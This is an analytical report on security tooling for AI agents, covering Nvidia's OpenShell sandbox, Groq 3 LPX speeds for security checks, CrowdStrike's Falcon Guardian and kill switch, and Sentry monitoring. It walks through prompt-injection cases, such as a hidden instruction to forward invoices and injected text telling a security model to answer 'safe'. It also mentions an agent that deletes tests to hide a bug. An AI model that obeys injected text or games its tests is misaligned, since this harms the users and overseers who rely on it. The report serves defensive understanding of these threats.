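In a task with *n* tool calls, the agent's model runs *n* + 1 times, because it needs a last run to write the answer. Checking every request and reply takes 2(*n* + 1) checks, checking every tool call and result takes 2*n*, and the user's question takes one more:

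2(*n* + 1) + 2*n* + 1 = 4*n* + 3

The director's question needed four tool calls, so it would need 19 checks. A task with 20 calls would need 83. This fits Nvidia's estimate of tens or even hundreds of decisions in a session.

Some of these checks can run while the agent works. The agent's model could start reading a complaint while the security model checks it, and the harness could discard the result if the check fails. A tool call has to wait for its check, because actions such as sending an email or a payment can't be undone.

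If all 83 checks run one after another, they add about 37 seconds to the task at 450 milliseconds each, or about 6 seconds at 70 milliseconds each. A company could also check less often, perhaps only before the agent sends data out or changes a record. That might still stop the theft of the customer list at the last step, but it would miss the injected text that led to the attempt, and the agent could spend an hour following the wrong instructions before then.

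### The design of Groq 3 LPX

Nvidia licensed the technology from Groq, an American chip company, without buying the company. Groq announced the non-exclusive license in December 2025, and its founder, Jonathan Ross, moved to Nvidia. Groq still operates under its own name and, according to *Groq Among the First to Bring NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX and Vera Rubin NVL72 to Market*, offers the platform to its own customers. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Nvidia's dedicated inference accelerator Groq 3 LPX enters full production* that LPX entered full production in August.

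An LPX rack contains 256 chips called LPUs. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of very fast on-chip memory, for a total of 128 gigabytes per rack, according to *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, an unofficial wiki page that draws on Nvidia's material. A model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, can stay in this memory next to the circuits that use them. A GPU keeps most of them in separate memory chips and has to keep fetching them.

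Each LPU holds so little that a model has to be spread over many of them. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 27 gigabytes and needs at least 54 LPUs. They share the work on each check, which can make it much quicker. Reading 8,000 tokens with such a model takes roughly 2 × 27 billion × 8,000, or 432 trillion, calculations. The wiki lists the rack's peak speed as 315 quadrillion calculations a second, which would finish the reading in 1.4 milliseconds. No real system reaches its peak, but a single GPU has far less computing power for each check.

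Splitting the work helps only if the chips spend little time waiting for each other. On an ordinary network, two chips may need the same link at once, and the network must settle the conflict before either message gets through. In another technical post, Nvidia lists this among the delays that LPX reduces. It does so by having the compiler, which prepares a model to run on the chips, schedule calculations and data transfers in advance. In *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*, Peddie (2026) says this predictable execution is aimed at interactive agent workloads.

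LPX's consistent speed suits security checks because an agent has to wait for the slow ones too. An AI-generated summary on Nvidia's post puts LPX's 95th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 5% of checks exceed, within 2% of the median. For decisions by Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the summary reports that the median delay was 11 times lower on LPX than on older hardware, and the 95th-percentile delay 26 times lower. These figures imply that the 95th-percentile delay on the older hardware was about 2.4 times the median (26 ÷ 11 × 1.02). In a task with 83 checks, about four would take at least that long on the older hardware.

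However, Nvidia designed LPX mainly to generate text quickly. Its best-known result is 3,400 output tokens a second from Gemma 4 31B, which StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* puts in its headline. A security model reads a lot and writes very little, so this record is a poor guide to how fast LPX can check an agent.

### What "up to 20 times" measures

In the December release, Nvidia said that CrowdStrike, Cisco, Cloudflare, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI had seen their security models run up to 20 times as fast on LPX as on "existing systems". The technical post compares LPX with "common hardware setups used in the cybersecurity industry", which also doesn't identify a particular machine.

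自由時報 reports more narrowly that, in Nvidia's tests, the decision model in CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian processed its input up to 20 times as fast. Input processing, or prefill, happens before a model produces any output. Hart (2026), in *Groq 3 LPX Cuts AI Threat Detection 20x Faster*, also ties the figure to prefill and adds that nobody has published an independent benchmark of this setup.

If LPX shortens the other stages less than it shortens input processing, the whole check speeds up by less than 20 times. In each of the invented examples below, input processing takes 400 milliseconds on the old hardware and 20 on LPX, while the other stages take the same time on both.

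| Type of check | Other stages | Total before | Total on LPX | Whole check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes a short answer | 50 ms of output | 450 ms | 70 ms | 6.4 times as fast |
| Same model, reached over a network | 50 ms of output, 50 ms of travel | 500 ms | 120 ms | 4.2 times as fast |
| Decision model on site | 5 ms of output | 405 ms | 25 ms | 16 times as fast |

Decision models gain the most because they spend nearly all their time processing input. Nvidia's figure is therefore more relevant to Falcon Guardian than to a chatbot, as long as network delays don't cancel out the time saved.

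The whole task speeds up much less than the individual checks do. If the director's question takes 100 seconds without checks, 19 checks of 450 milliseconds each bring the total to about 108.6 seconds. At 70 milliseconds each, the total is about 101.3 seconds, or about 7% less. LPX helps more when an agent makes many short tool calls, because checking takes up a larger share of its time.

The AI-generated summary also reports about 17 times lower delay for ModernBERT, a small model for classifying text. For the 27-billion-parameter Clef, it reports a speedup of about 30 times with inputs of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. That exceeds the stated maximum of 20, so either the figures come from different comparisons or one of them is wrong. The range of 11 to 30 times, depending on the model, is safer to rely on, but it is still a seller's result.

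If the older setup had only one or two GPUs, part of LPX's advantage comes from using far more chips. A buyer therefore needs to know how many checks each system completes per dollar, as well as how long one check takes. Few companies will run enough checks to keep an LPX rack busy, so most will probably use one through a security company's cloud service, which brings back the network delay.

### CrowdStrike's products and tests

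CrowdStrike is best known for endpoint detection and response, software that runs on each of a company's computers, records what programs do and lets security staff stop an attack. Its Falcon Guardian applies the same approach to AI agents. In *CrowdStrike Unveils Falcon Guardian to Secure AI Agents Where They Execute*, CrowdStrike (2026) argues that it is well placed to do this because its software already runs on hundreds of millions of devices.

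CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said at the launch that "governance alone can't stop an agent already in motion" (BizTech, 2026). He is partly right, because OpenShell's rules don't stop an agent from misusing access it has been given, but they do stop some actions as they happen.

CrowdStrike has announced several connections between Falcon Guardian and other companies' products, and they are at very different stages.

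| Announced in 2026 | Product or integration | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| August | Faster security models on chips from Cerebras | Partnership announced |
| 1 September | Falcon Guardian | Launched |
| 21 October | Connection to OpenShell | Work under way |
| 21 October | Connection to Sentry | Planned, with no delivery date |
| 3 November | AI Kill Switch | Launched, then extended to OpenShell |
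| 1 December | Security models on Groq 3 LPX | Under evaluation |

Hart's headline suggests that CrowdStrike already detects threats faster with LPX, but the article describes the company as evaluating the hardware. CrowdStrike will use Cerebras's fast chips for the same kind of work, according to StorageNewsletter's *CrowdStrike and Cerebras Partner to Power AI Detection and Response* (2026). Nvidia's result gives CrowdStrike a reason to consider LPX, but a useful test would also compare LPX with Cerebras's chips.

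Through the OpenShell connection, CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian would receive information about an agent's prompts, exchanges with models and actions, and show it alongside other threats, according to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Starts OpenShell Work and Plans NVIDIA Sentry Link* (2026). A customer's security team could then connect an agent's strange behavior with, say, a stolen password on the same computer.

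CrowdStrike's AI Kill Switch is for an agent that has already gone wrong. In *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, Subin (2026) reported for CNBC that it can stop the agent, prevent it from restarting and cut off its access to the company network. It also uses gateways, which sit between agents and AI models, to block the agent from the models that guide it. In *CrowdStrike Introduces AI Kill Switch*, CrowdStrike (2026) calls this control over model access a foundation for coordinated containment across its products.

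Blocking the model keeps the agent from choosing new steps, but a script it has already started could continue. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told CNBC that the company can also kill the process and that the choice is binary. Hart reports that the switch can stop one agent without halting every workflow that depends on it. Any step that needs the stopped agent's result must wait or use a substitute.

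A person has to decide to use the switch. If an agent makes a tool call every five seconds and an analyst takes two minutes to review the alert, the agent makes 24 more calls in the meantime. Detecting the problem 380 milliseconds sooner would hardly change that number. Faster checks matter when software automatically blocks an action before it runs.

CrowdStrike's evidence of the threat also supports automatic blocking. Hart reports that the fastest breakout the company has observed, in which an intruder moved from the first compromised computer to another, took 27 seconds. A person can easily take longer than that to respond, while a check takes either 70 or 450 milliseconds. Hart also cites CrowdStrike's count of more than 90 organizations where attackers injected malicious prompts into legitimate AI tools in 2025, stealing credentials and cryptocurrency.

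### The other five security companies

Clef is already in use on Workers AI, Cloudflare's hosted service for running models, independently of the LPX tests. Cloudflare has also published the model under the Apache 2.0 license. According to the documentation, Clef was 2.5 times as fast at the median as Jev, a rival decision model, over 43 benchmark runs. Cloudflare's *clef* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, lists both text and images as inputs, which could help with instructions hidden in a screenshot.

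Cloudflare also has an older product that checks prompts and replies passing between users and AI models. Cloudflare's *Keep AI interactions secure and risk-free with Guardrails in AI Gateway* describes the product running Llama Guard 3, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on GPUs across Cloudflare's network. Placing the GPUs near users shortens the distance data travels for each check, so a faster rack farther away wouldn't necessarily return a result sooner.

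On 26 October, Fortinet announced a cloud service that adds AI inspection to its FortiGate firewalls, according to IT Business Net's *Fortinet Expands AI Security with the FortiGuard Inline AI Security Service* (2026). Customers can turn it on without installing separate equipment, and those with stricter privacy needs can run Fortinet's FortiAIGate in their own data centers, according to Fortinet (2026). Fortinet plans to use LPX later, both to check live traffic and to support security teams, according to a Fortinet post linked from Nvidia's release.

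For Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI, the release gives only the "up to 20x" result that it reports for all six companies. That wording would be accurate even if one company reached 20 times and the other five gained much less. It also doesn't show that any of these three companies has put LPX into a product.

Companies not on Nvidia's list also make these tools. On 21 October, SentinelOne, a CrowdStrike competitor, introduced its own system for monitoring agents as they run, Hart reported.

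### Accuracy and false alarms

Faster hardware doesn't make a security model more accurate. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful, and a security model catches 99% of the harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 would be real. At three minutes each, a day's alarms would take an analyst about 505 hours to review.

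| Harmless actions wrongly flagged | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 99 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99 | 91% |

For half the alarms to be real, the model can wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 10,000. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% would add just one real alarm.

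False alarms also interrupt ordinary work if the system blocks whatever the model flags. If each check has an independent 1% chance of error, a harmless task with 83 checks has a 57% chance of being wrongly stopped at least once (1 − 0.99⁸³). A company with this problem will probably raise the threshold for blocking, which will let more attacks through.

In September, CrowdStrike launched SafeMind, a family of security models built on Nvidia's open Nemotron models. It trained them on data from its own sensors, its analysts' notes on confirmed attacks and 15 years of incident response work. Riley (2026) writes in *CrowdStrike builds security frontier models with Nvidia and opens an AI lab* that CrowdStrike reported a detection rate 29% higher than other models', but that the announcement neither named those models nor described the method. Without those details, the figure is hard to interpret.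 It also came from CrowdStrike's own evaluations, according to Futurum's *CrowdStrike Bets on Its Own Models to Secure the AI Revolution*.

If 29% is a relative gain, the other models must have caught less than 78% of the threats, because a higher starting rate would put SafeMind above 100%. For example, a rise from 70% to about 90% would be a 29% relative gain. But a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a model that flagged everything would detect every attack.

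It is also unclear whether the figure applies to checks on agents. Riley describes two SafeMind models with other purposes. Red Tempest imitates attackers, and Blue Solano contains attacks as CrowdStrike's responders would. Hart describes SafeMind models that screen agents' inputs for injected instructions. The 29% may come from a different model or task than the one Nvidia tested on LPX.

A company can measure the false-alarm rate itself by running a security model for a few weeks without letting it block anything. Nearly all the traffic will be harmless, so nearly all the alarms will be false, and the rate soon becomes clear. The catch rate is harder to measure because real attacks are rare. The company would have to stage its own attacks, and a real attacker may well try something its testers didn't think of.

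Speed can still improve accuracy indirectly. In the time an older system needs to run a small model on one tool call, LPX might run a larger model that also reads the agent's earlier steps. CrowdStrike gives this reason for its work with Cerebras, whose chips let it run "even more powerful" models at the same pace. A second model could also review whatever the first one flags, which would remove many false alarms if the two made different mistakes. But models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes.

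Fixed rules can reduce the number of judgments the model has to make. Arcjet's *AI agent security* recommends first applying rules that take little compute and can be inspected, then using a model only for the cases that remain. Arcjet sells security software, but it says the research firm Gartner recommended the same order in guidance published in February 2026. It also cites Gartner as saying that security teams used to fixed rules hesitate to trust small language models because those models can be wrong.

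Arcjet warns that a second model gives attackers a second target for prompt injection. The hidden text in the complaint could tell any security software to classify it as safe. A decision model limits the damage because it can't call tools or send messages, but the attacker only needs it to return a false "safe". Arcjet also cites research by Nvidia's security testers, who found that instructions that don't look like text can get past filters on an agent's input. These weaknesses are a good reason to keep OpenShell's rules in place after adding a security model.

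### Sentry's view from outside the host

OpenShell and most security software run on the same computer as the agent (the host), so an attacker who takes over the host may be able to switch them off. Kerravala (2026), in *Nvidia built the AI factory*, gives the example of a critical flaw in the Nvidia Container Toolkit, disclosed by the security company Wiz in 2025, that let programs escape from their containers. Red Hat's kernel attack on OpenShell had a similar effect.

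Kerravala reported on 1 October that Nvidia had launched Sentry that week, as part of a set of agent security tools that also includes OpenShell. Sentry runs on the server's BlueField-4 DPU. In Nvidia's diagram, the DPU lies between the agent's environment and the tools, data and models the agent uses. The DPU is isolated from the host in hardware, so Sentry can keep monitoring and enforcing rules even after an attacker has taken over the host's software.

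Sentry examines network requests and selected parts of the host's memory, EconoTimes reports. A DPU can observe where a connection goes, when it opens and how much data it carries. Memory can show which programs are running and whether someone has altered them. If an attacker disabled OpenShell's supervisor and opened a direct connection to an unlisted address, Sentry could in principle detect both actions.

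According to the AI-generated summary of Nvidia's October post, Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds of detecting a violation. The simplest way to do this is to cut off the network, because all the server's traffic passes through the DPU. That would stop a leak to an outside website, but it might not stop a program from deleting files on the host, because deleting them needs no network connection.

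Sentry can't determine why an agent acted. If the director's agent uploads sales figures to an approved website, the DPU handles the same kind of connection whether the director requested the upload or a hidden instruction caused it. A rule could flag unusually large uploads, but it would also flag a large report that the director wanted to send. The agent that deletes tests to hide a bug is even harder to catch, because the deletion may cause no network traffic.

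Even basic facts about an agent's activity can be hard to establish from outside the host. Most network traffic is encrypted, so the DPU can identify its destination but can't read its contents unless it has the keys or finds the text in memory. OpenShell's supervisor avoids this problem because it can inspect a request before sending it on. Reading memory is also difficult because software must interpret the raw data correctly, and an update to the host's operating system can change how that data is arranged.

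The two approaches could work together, with a security model checking whether an action fits the task and Sentry isolating the agent if the mismatch is serious enough. CrowdStrike appears to be planning something similar. *CrowdStrike and NVIDIA Expand AI Agent Security from Software to Silicon* (CrowdStrike, 2026) describes extending Falcon Guardian from the agent's runtime to enforcement in hardware. However, a false alarm could cut off a harmless agent just as quickly, before anyone had looked at it. It would make sense to reserve automatic quarantine for clear violations, such as a disabled supervisor, and have a person review the rest.

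Nvidia expects Sentry to be available in early 2027. Buyers will also need servers with BlueField-4.

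## Who adopted the tools, and how far each has got

Sentry won't arrive until 2027, but companies can already build OpenShell into their products. Nvidia said in its December release that ten American companies had adopted OpenShell: CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM, Nous Research, Palantir, Perplexity, Rockwell Automation, ServiceNow and Skild AI. These companies were at very different stages. ServiceNow had OpenShell in its desktop agent by June, while Nous Research had only begun its integration when the list came out.

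The table grades the ten companies on Nvidia's list, plus Anthropic, which isn't on it but is working on an integration. "Named without detail" means Nvidia lists the company without giving a product or stage, so the company may be further along than its grade suggests.

| Company | Where OpenShell would run | Grade | Date of evidence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow | Arc desktop agent | Probably in a product customers can use | 1 June and 1 December |
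| Perplexity | Portable Computer, Windows app | Beta due in the first week of December | 2 December |
| CrowdStrike | Alongside Falcon Guardian | Integration under way | 21 October |
| Nous Research | Hermes Agent | Integration under way | 1 December |
| Anthropic (not on the list) | Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents | Integration under way | 1 December |
| IBM | Possibly Red Hat's AI platform | Named without detail | 1 December |
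| Databricks | Not specified | Named without detail | 1 December |
| EY | Not specified | Named without detail | 1 December |
| Palantir | Not specified | Named without detail | 1 December |
| Rockwell Automation | Not specified | Named without detail | 1 December |
| Skild AI | Not specified | Named without detail | 1 December |

Most of this evidence comes from Nvidia, which benefits from a long list of adopters. The adopters' own release notes would be better evidence of what customers can use, because those companies have to support the finished products.

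### Desktop agents

A desktop agent runs on a person's own computer, alongside their documents, saved passwords and open accounts. Unless it is restricted, it can usually access whatever that person can. OpenShell therefore has more to protect on a desktop than in a server sandbox that starts out nearly empty.

Perplexity, the AI search company, makes Portable Computer, a platform for running agents locally. Delgado's post, which Nvidia updated on 2 December, still described the OpenShell beta for the Windows app as "coming later this week" and directed users to an Nvidia account on X for news of the release. This is good evidence that Perplexity had scheduled a beta, but it doesn't show that the beta came out on time. 自由時報 implies that Perplexity already uses OpenShell in a product the newspaper calls Perplexity Computer. Delgado's post is more reliable on timing because it specifies the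 app, the release stage and the week.

Once the beta is out, much of its value will depend on Perplexity's default settings. A developer may write a policy, but someone who installs an agent to sort holiday photos probably won't. If the default lets the agent read the whole documents folder and contact any website, the sandbox will prevent little of the harm that person is likely to care about.

ServiceNow sells software that large companies use to manage IT support and other internal work. Delgado's descriptions of its desktop agent, Arc, seem to conflict. Delgado writes in the post's opening summary that OpenShell "is coming to" both Portable Computer and Arc, but writes further down that ServiceNow built Arc "from the ground up on OpenShell".

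The second description is almost certainly right. Six months earlier, Nvidia listed ServiceNow among its recent integrations and wrote that ServiceNow had secured Arc, then called Project Arc, with OpenShell. 杨 also says ServiceNow uses OpenShell in Arc. The summary probably described Arc and Portable Computer in one sentence, using wording that fits only Portable Computer.

It is less clear whether every ServiceNow customer can install Arc today. A release to customers seems likely, because Arc's name no longer includes "Project" and Nvidia links to a ServiceNow product page for it. But a product page can also advertise software that only selected customers can get. A company considering Arc should ask ServiceNow which version of OpenShell it includes, since OpenShell has changed a great deal since June.

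Nous Research is at an earlier stage. According to 自由時報, the company has started integrating OpenShell into Hermes Agent and, like Perplexity, wants to make agents safer on Windows. Hermes is free, open-source software that people run on their own machines, with desktop apps for Windows and Mac.

Hermes users could try OpenShell without waiting for this work, through Nvidia's NemoClaw blueprints, which are ready-made configurations for building agents. By late October, the blueprints supported Hermes and two other harnesses and used OpenShell to limit agents' access, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's NemoClaw Blueprints Support Three AI Agent Harnesses*. Nvidia also advertises that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can run inside OpenShell without code changes.

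Running an unmodified agent in a sandbox is less convenient than using an agent designed for one. The user has to install OpenShell and write a policy, and the agent may mistake a blocked request for a broken website, as Pi did in Nvidia's walkthrough. An integrated version of Hermes could install the sandbox itself, explain why a request was blocked and ask the user for permission. Nous Research would have to build those features, and the announcement includes no commitment to do so.

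Hermes is also a demanding test for OpenShell because it has so many features. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent* advertises connections to Telegram, Discord, Slack, WhatsApp, Signal and email, memory that persists between tasks, and skills the agent writes for itself. Each messaging service needs network access and can bring in injected text or carry data out.

A stranger could send Hermes a message with a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to an outside account. Hermes could save the instruction in its memory and follow it a week later when processing the month's invoices. OpenShell can keep Hermes from opening a folder of tax records or contacting an unlisted website. But Hermes needs to write to its memory and send messages, so a policy that lets it work normally would probably also let it store the instruction and forward the invoices through WhatsApp. Nvidia's signatures don't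 help either, because they cover the skills Nvidia publishes and not the ones Hermes writes.

### Claude Managed Agents on the customer's own machines

Claude Managed Agents is Anthropic's platform for agents that work for long periods without supervision. It supplies the harness, sandboxes, credential handling and a stored history of each session. Anthropic first ran all of this itself. On 12 November 2026, it announced a private beta in which customers run the whole service in their own cloud or data center (*Operate Claude Managed Agents inside your security perimeter*). Customers must request access through their Anthropic account team.

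自由時報 and 杨 both report that Anthropic and Nvidia are working to integrate OpenShell with this self-hosted version. The self-hosted version is in private beta.

Customers can now choose among three arrangements, which KIberblick's *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz* (2026) compares.

| Arrangement | Who runs the sandboxes | Who runs the harness and keeps the history | Where the model runs |
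|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted sandboxes, since May 2026 | Customer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted Managed Agents, since 12 November | Customer | Customer | Anthropic or another provider the customer chooses |

For example, an agent might fix a broken software build overnight. In the self-hosted version, the harness runs on the customer's server. When Claude requests a configuration file, a worker on the customer's machines opens it in a sandbox. The server saves the result in the customer's database, and then the harness passes it to Claude.

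The file stays on the customer's machine, but its contents go to whoever runs the model. Vonk (2026), in *Self-hosted Managed Agents*, points out that the model's operator also receives every tool result, including command output and any web pages the agent fetches. Vonk worked from Anthropic's documentation and hasn't run the beta, but Anthropic describes the same flow. Anthropic lets customers send requests to it directly, to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or through their own gateway.

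Anthropic holds the agent's credentials in the hosted service, but in the self-hosted version only the customer does. Pogorelec (2026), in *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*, explains that a proxy outside the sandbox adds the credential to a request, so the agent's code never handles it. This protection covers tools that use the Model Context Protocol and "supported API calls". Pogorelec advises checking any other service before the agent goes live.

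A password written in an ordinary file has no such protection. If the build agent opens a settings file that contains a database password, the password goes to the model provider with the rest of the file.

Customers who run their own sandboxes also control network access. Each environment can have a list of allowed hosts, which these customers enforce in their own firewall, and they are responsible for any mistakes in the firewall rules. Anthropic suggests that a build agent might need only the company's code host and the registry it downloads software packages from.

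OpenShell would overlap with some of these protections, since it also keeps credentials away from the agent and blocks unlisted addresses. Its clearest addition would be control over files. Vonk notes that the list of allowed hosts limits where an agent can connect but not what reaches the model. An OpenShell policy that leaves out the settings folder would stop the agent from reading the password, so the harness couldn't send it to the model.

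OpenShell could also narrow the network rules. If the rules only list allowed hosts, any program in the sandbox can contact the code host, including a script that an attacker got the agent to write. OpenShell can restrict the connection to one program and to read-only requests. Neither 自由時報 nor 杨 explains how Anthropic and Nvidia will divide the work between their two systems, so these are possible benefits, not announced features.

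The two sets of logs could also complement each other. Managed Agents records each tool call and its result, and security teams can export that record to their monitoring tools. But if a tool call starts a script, the record may contain only the command and its output. OpenShell's log would add the connections the script tried to open.

Anthropic still controls a few things when customers self-host. If a customer uses Anthropic's own interface to Claude, each model request carries identifiers for the session, the agent and the environment, which the customer can't turn off. According to Vonk, these contain no names or content but encode when the customer's server created them. By default, a different Claude model may answer if a safety filter declines a request. Customers can disable this fallback. The switch isn't announced when it happens, but it appears in the session history. An auditor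 who wants to know which model approved a code change would need to check whether the fallback was enabled.

Data retention is a stronger reason to self-host. Some organizations have an agreement that Anthropic will keep none of their data. That agreement can't cover the hosted service, where Anthropic stores session histories until the customer deletes them. In the self-hosted version, the customer stores the histories and the agreement covers the requests to Claude. But the server never deletes sessions just for being old, so a customer who sets no deletion policy will build up an archive of everything its agents have read.

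Customers may also have to act within eight hours if Anthropic flags a safety risk in the software. *What self-hosted Claude Managed Agents means for you* (Owen, 2026) attributes this to a report by the technology site The New Stack, so the claim is second-hand and worth checking against the contract. If the report is right, the deadline for a warning sent at 5 p.m. on a Friday would be 1 a.m. on Saturday, 56 hours before an office team returned at 9 a.m. on Monday. Customers would then need staff on call, which a small company might find harder to arrange than the servers.

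### Databricks, EY, IBM and Palantir

Databricks runs a platform where companies store and analyze their data. An OpenShell sandbox could control which agents may connect to that platform, but the platform's own permissions would still have to limit which tables each agent can query.

EY is an accounting and consulting firm, so "adopted" could mean that its own staff run agents in OpenShell or that its consultants recommend it to clients. Only internal use would show that EY trusts OpenShell with confidential audit files.

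IBM owns Red Hat, whose work on OpenShell may be why IBM is on the list. If so, there is more work behind IBM's adoption than its grade suggests, although most companies wouldn't use Red Hat's developer preview for important work. IBM also joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July to build open security tools (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*), but membership isn't evidence that IBM uses OpenShell. Anthropic, which didn't join the alliance, is now working on an OpenShell integration.

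Palantir makes software that combines an organization's data and helps it plan operations. 杨 names it among the companies working with Nvidia to spread OpenShell among businesses, the public sector and individual users, but doesn't name a product. In June, Nvidia described a separate project in which Palantir was adding Nvidia's Nemotron models to AI FDE, an agent for building systems on Palantir's platform. That project doesn't confirm 杨's December claim, because using an Nvidia model doesn't require OpenShell.

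One purpose of the June work was to build air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. An air gap prevents an agent from sending files to a public website, but the agent could still change the wrong record or open another team's files, so OpenShell's file and network rules would be useful there. Palantir would also need to supply the model locally. Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents wouldn't work there because it has to send each request to a model provider.

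Some companies missing from the December list had given more detail in June. Cadence, which makes chip design software, was using OpenShell to secure its ChipStack agent, whose first customer was Nvidia. SAP was building OpenShell into Joule Studio, its software for business agents, and Siemens was integrating it into an agent for designing electronics. SAP and Siemens are German, so they wouldn't appear on a list of American companies. Cadence is American, though, so the ten companies listed aren't simply the most advanced American users.

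### Agents that can move machines

Rockwell Automation makes the controllers and software that run factory equipment, and Skild AI develops AI models that control robots. A bad decision by an agent in their products could injure someone, and restoring a backup can't undo an injury.

In a factory, as in an office, an OpenShell permission lets a specific program contact a specific address. That address might belong to the controller of a bottling line, and the request could read a motor's temperature or start the motor.

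If the controller accepts ordinary web requests, OpenShell can allow the agent to read values and block it from changing them. Many factories use older industrial protocols instead. One of the most common, Modbus, carries reads and writes over the same connection and distinguishes them by a code inside each message. Unless OpenShell can interpret those messages, a rule has to allow both or block both. A factory could solve this by putting a small web service in front of the controller and configuring the service to offer only the readings the agent needs.

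Even a rule that separates reading from writing doesn't account for what is happening around the machine. Restarting a conveyor after a jam is routine when the line is clear but dangerous when a worker is reaching into it, and the agent sends the same request in both cases. Factories therefore need protection in the machine itself that works even when the agent, OpenShell and the network have all failed.

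| Agent's request | What an OpenShell rule could do | What the machine still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Read the conveyor's speed | Allow reading from that controller | Accurate sensors |
| Raise the speed | Allow or block the change | A maximum speed set in the controller |
| Restart after a jam | Allow or block the restart | A switch that keeps the line stopped while a guard is open |
| Stop the line | Allow the stop | An emergency stop button that needs no software |

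OpenShell's safety measures can also cause problems when an agent controls machinery. OpenShell freezes an agent when its sandbox loses contact with the supervisor, which is sensible if the agent is writing a report. But if an agent starts a pump and freezes before it can stop it, the pump keeps running until something else intervenes. Engineers commonly deal with this by having the pump's controller shut it down safely if no new signal arrives within a set time.

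A robot arm moving at one meter a second travels 45 centimeters during a 450-millisecond security check and 7 centimeters during a 70-millisecond one. Both distances are too far if a person is 5 centimeters away. Robots also adjust their motors many times a second, far too often to consult a language model each time. An agent would more likely choose the task, such as moving a box to a shelf, and leave the movement to a faster control system. OpenShell could check the agent's choice of task, but the control system would need its own limits on speed and force.

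杨 reports that GR00T 2, Nvidia's new robot model, assembled each of three toys with a success rate of at least 97% when a reasoning agent helped it, compared with 71–84% without one. A robot that succeeds 97% of the time still fails about 30 times in 1,000 attempts, and access rules don't prevent failures during permitted tasks, such as dropping a part. 杨 adds that Nvidia wants to make robots safer with computers certified for safety and with training in simulation, which address these failures more directly.

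Factories can use agents without letting them control machines. In June Nvidia described MoMClaw, a factory agent that the manufacturer Foxconn was building with OpenShell's controls. It would combine data from sensors and machines and produce action plans. If a person has to approve each plan, a poor one wastes time and perhaps reduces output. That seems a much better place to start than letting an agent write to a controller.

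### Government use

Many of the ten companies sell to governments, including CrowdStrike, Databricks, EY, IBM and ServiceNow. Palantir, the best-known example, has customers in the US military and intelligence agencies. Nvidia presents the public sector as a market for its agent tools, and the Department of War took part in the conference's panel on securing agents.

None of this shows that an agency has deployed the tools. All ten names on Nvidia's list are companies, and an agency can join a panel without running the software. The government work that 杨 describes is unrelated to agents. Booz Allen, a consulting firm and government contractor, is testing shared wireless networks with built-in AI computing at ten government sites. Readers of conference coverage could easily mistake these sites for OpenShell deployments.

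An agency could also get OpenShell as part of a contractor's product. If ServiceNow sold Arc to a federal department, for example, the department would depend on OpenShell without having chosen it separately. Its security staff would still need to review OpenShell, because US agencies normally have to authorize a system before they use it. That review could take longer because OpenShell is an experimental project.

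### Why vendors announce early, and what customers could gain

Announcing an integration takes a company very little effort. In return, its name appears beside well-known partners at a major conference, while OpenAI's disclosures have made customers nervous about agents. Nvidia gains too, because software companies are more likely to support a runtime that their competitors already support. In the small print of its June announcement, Nvidia warned that it would offer many of the products on a "when-and-if-available" basis, which protects both Nvidia and its partners if plans change.

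Companies that join early may also gain influence over OpenShell's governance, which would give them a better chance to shape the policy format before thousands of customers depend on it. Some of the ten have other ties to Nvidia. For example, Nous Research and Perplexity are among the partners that supply data and expertise for its Nemotron models.

Barkley wrote in November that hundreds of organizations had "put OpenShell to use". That is impressive for software less than a year old, but the number could include organizations that only tried OpenShell briefly as well as those that run it every day. A count of organizations using it in production would be more informative.

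Customers still have a good reason to want a shared runtime, because it reduces the number of connections they need. Suppose a company uses ten agent products and five systems for monitoring, passwords and approvals. Connecting each product to each system takes 10 × 5 = 50 connections. If all ten products run in OpenShell and all five systems connect to it, the company needs 10 + 5 = 15. Barkley describes OpenShell as built for this, with connections for a customer's own computing, model providers, credential storage and monitoring tools. The security team would also have one policy format to learn and one kind of log to search.

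The company gets this benefit only if vendors let it control OpenShell's policy. A vendor could build OpenShell into an agent, write a permissive policy and not let customers change it. Two products on Nvidia's list could therefore run in the same sandbox software and offer very different protection. Before buying, a customer should ask to see the default policy, and ask who can edit it and whether OpenShell blocks forbidden requests or only logs them.

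Because all ten of the company's agent products share the OpenShell runtime, they would all be exposed at once if someone found a way out of its sandbox. The project's developers could fix the flaw in one place, but the company would remain exposed until every vendor had released its own update.
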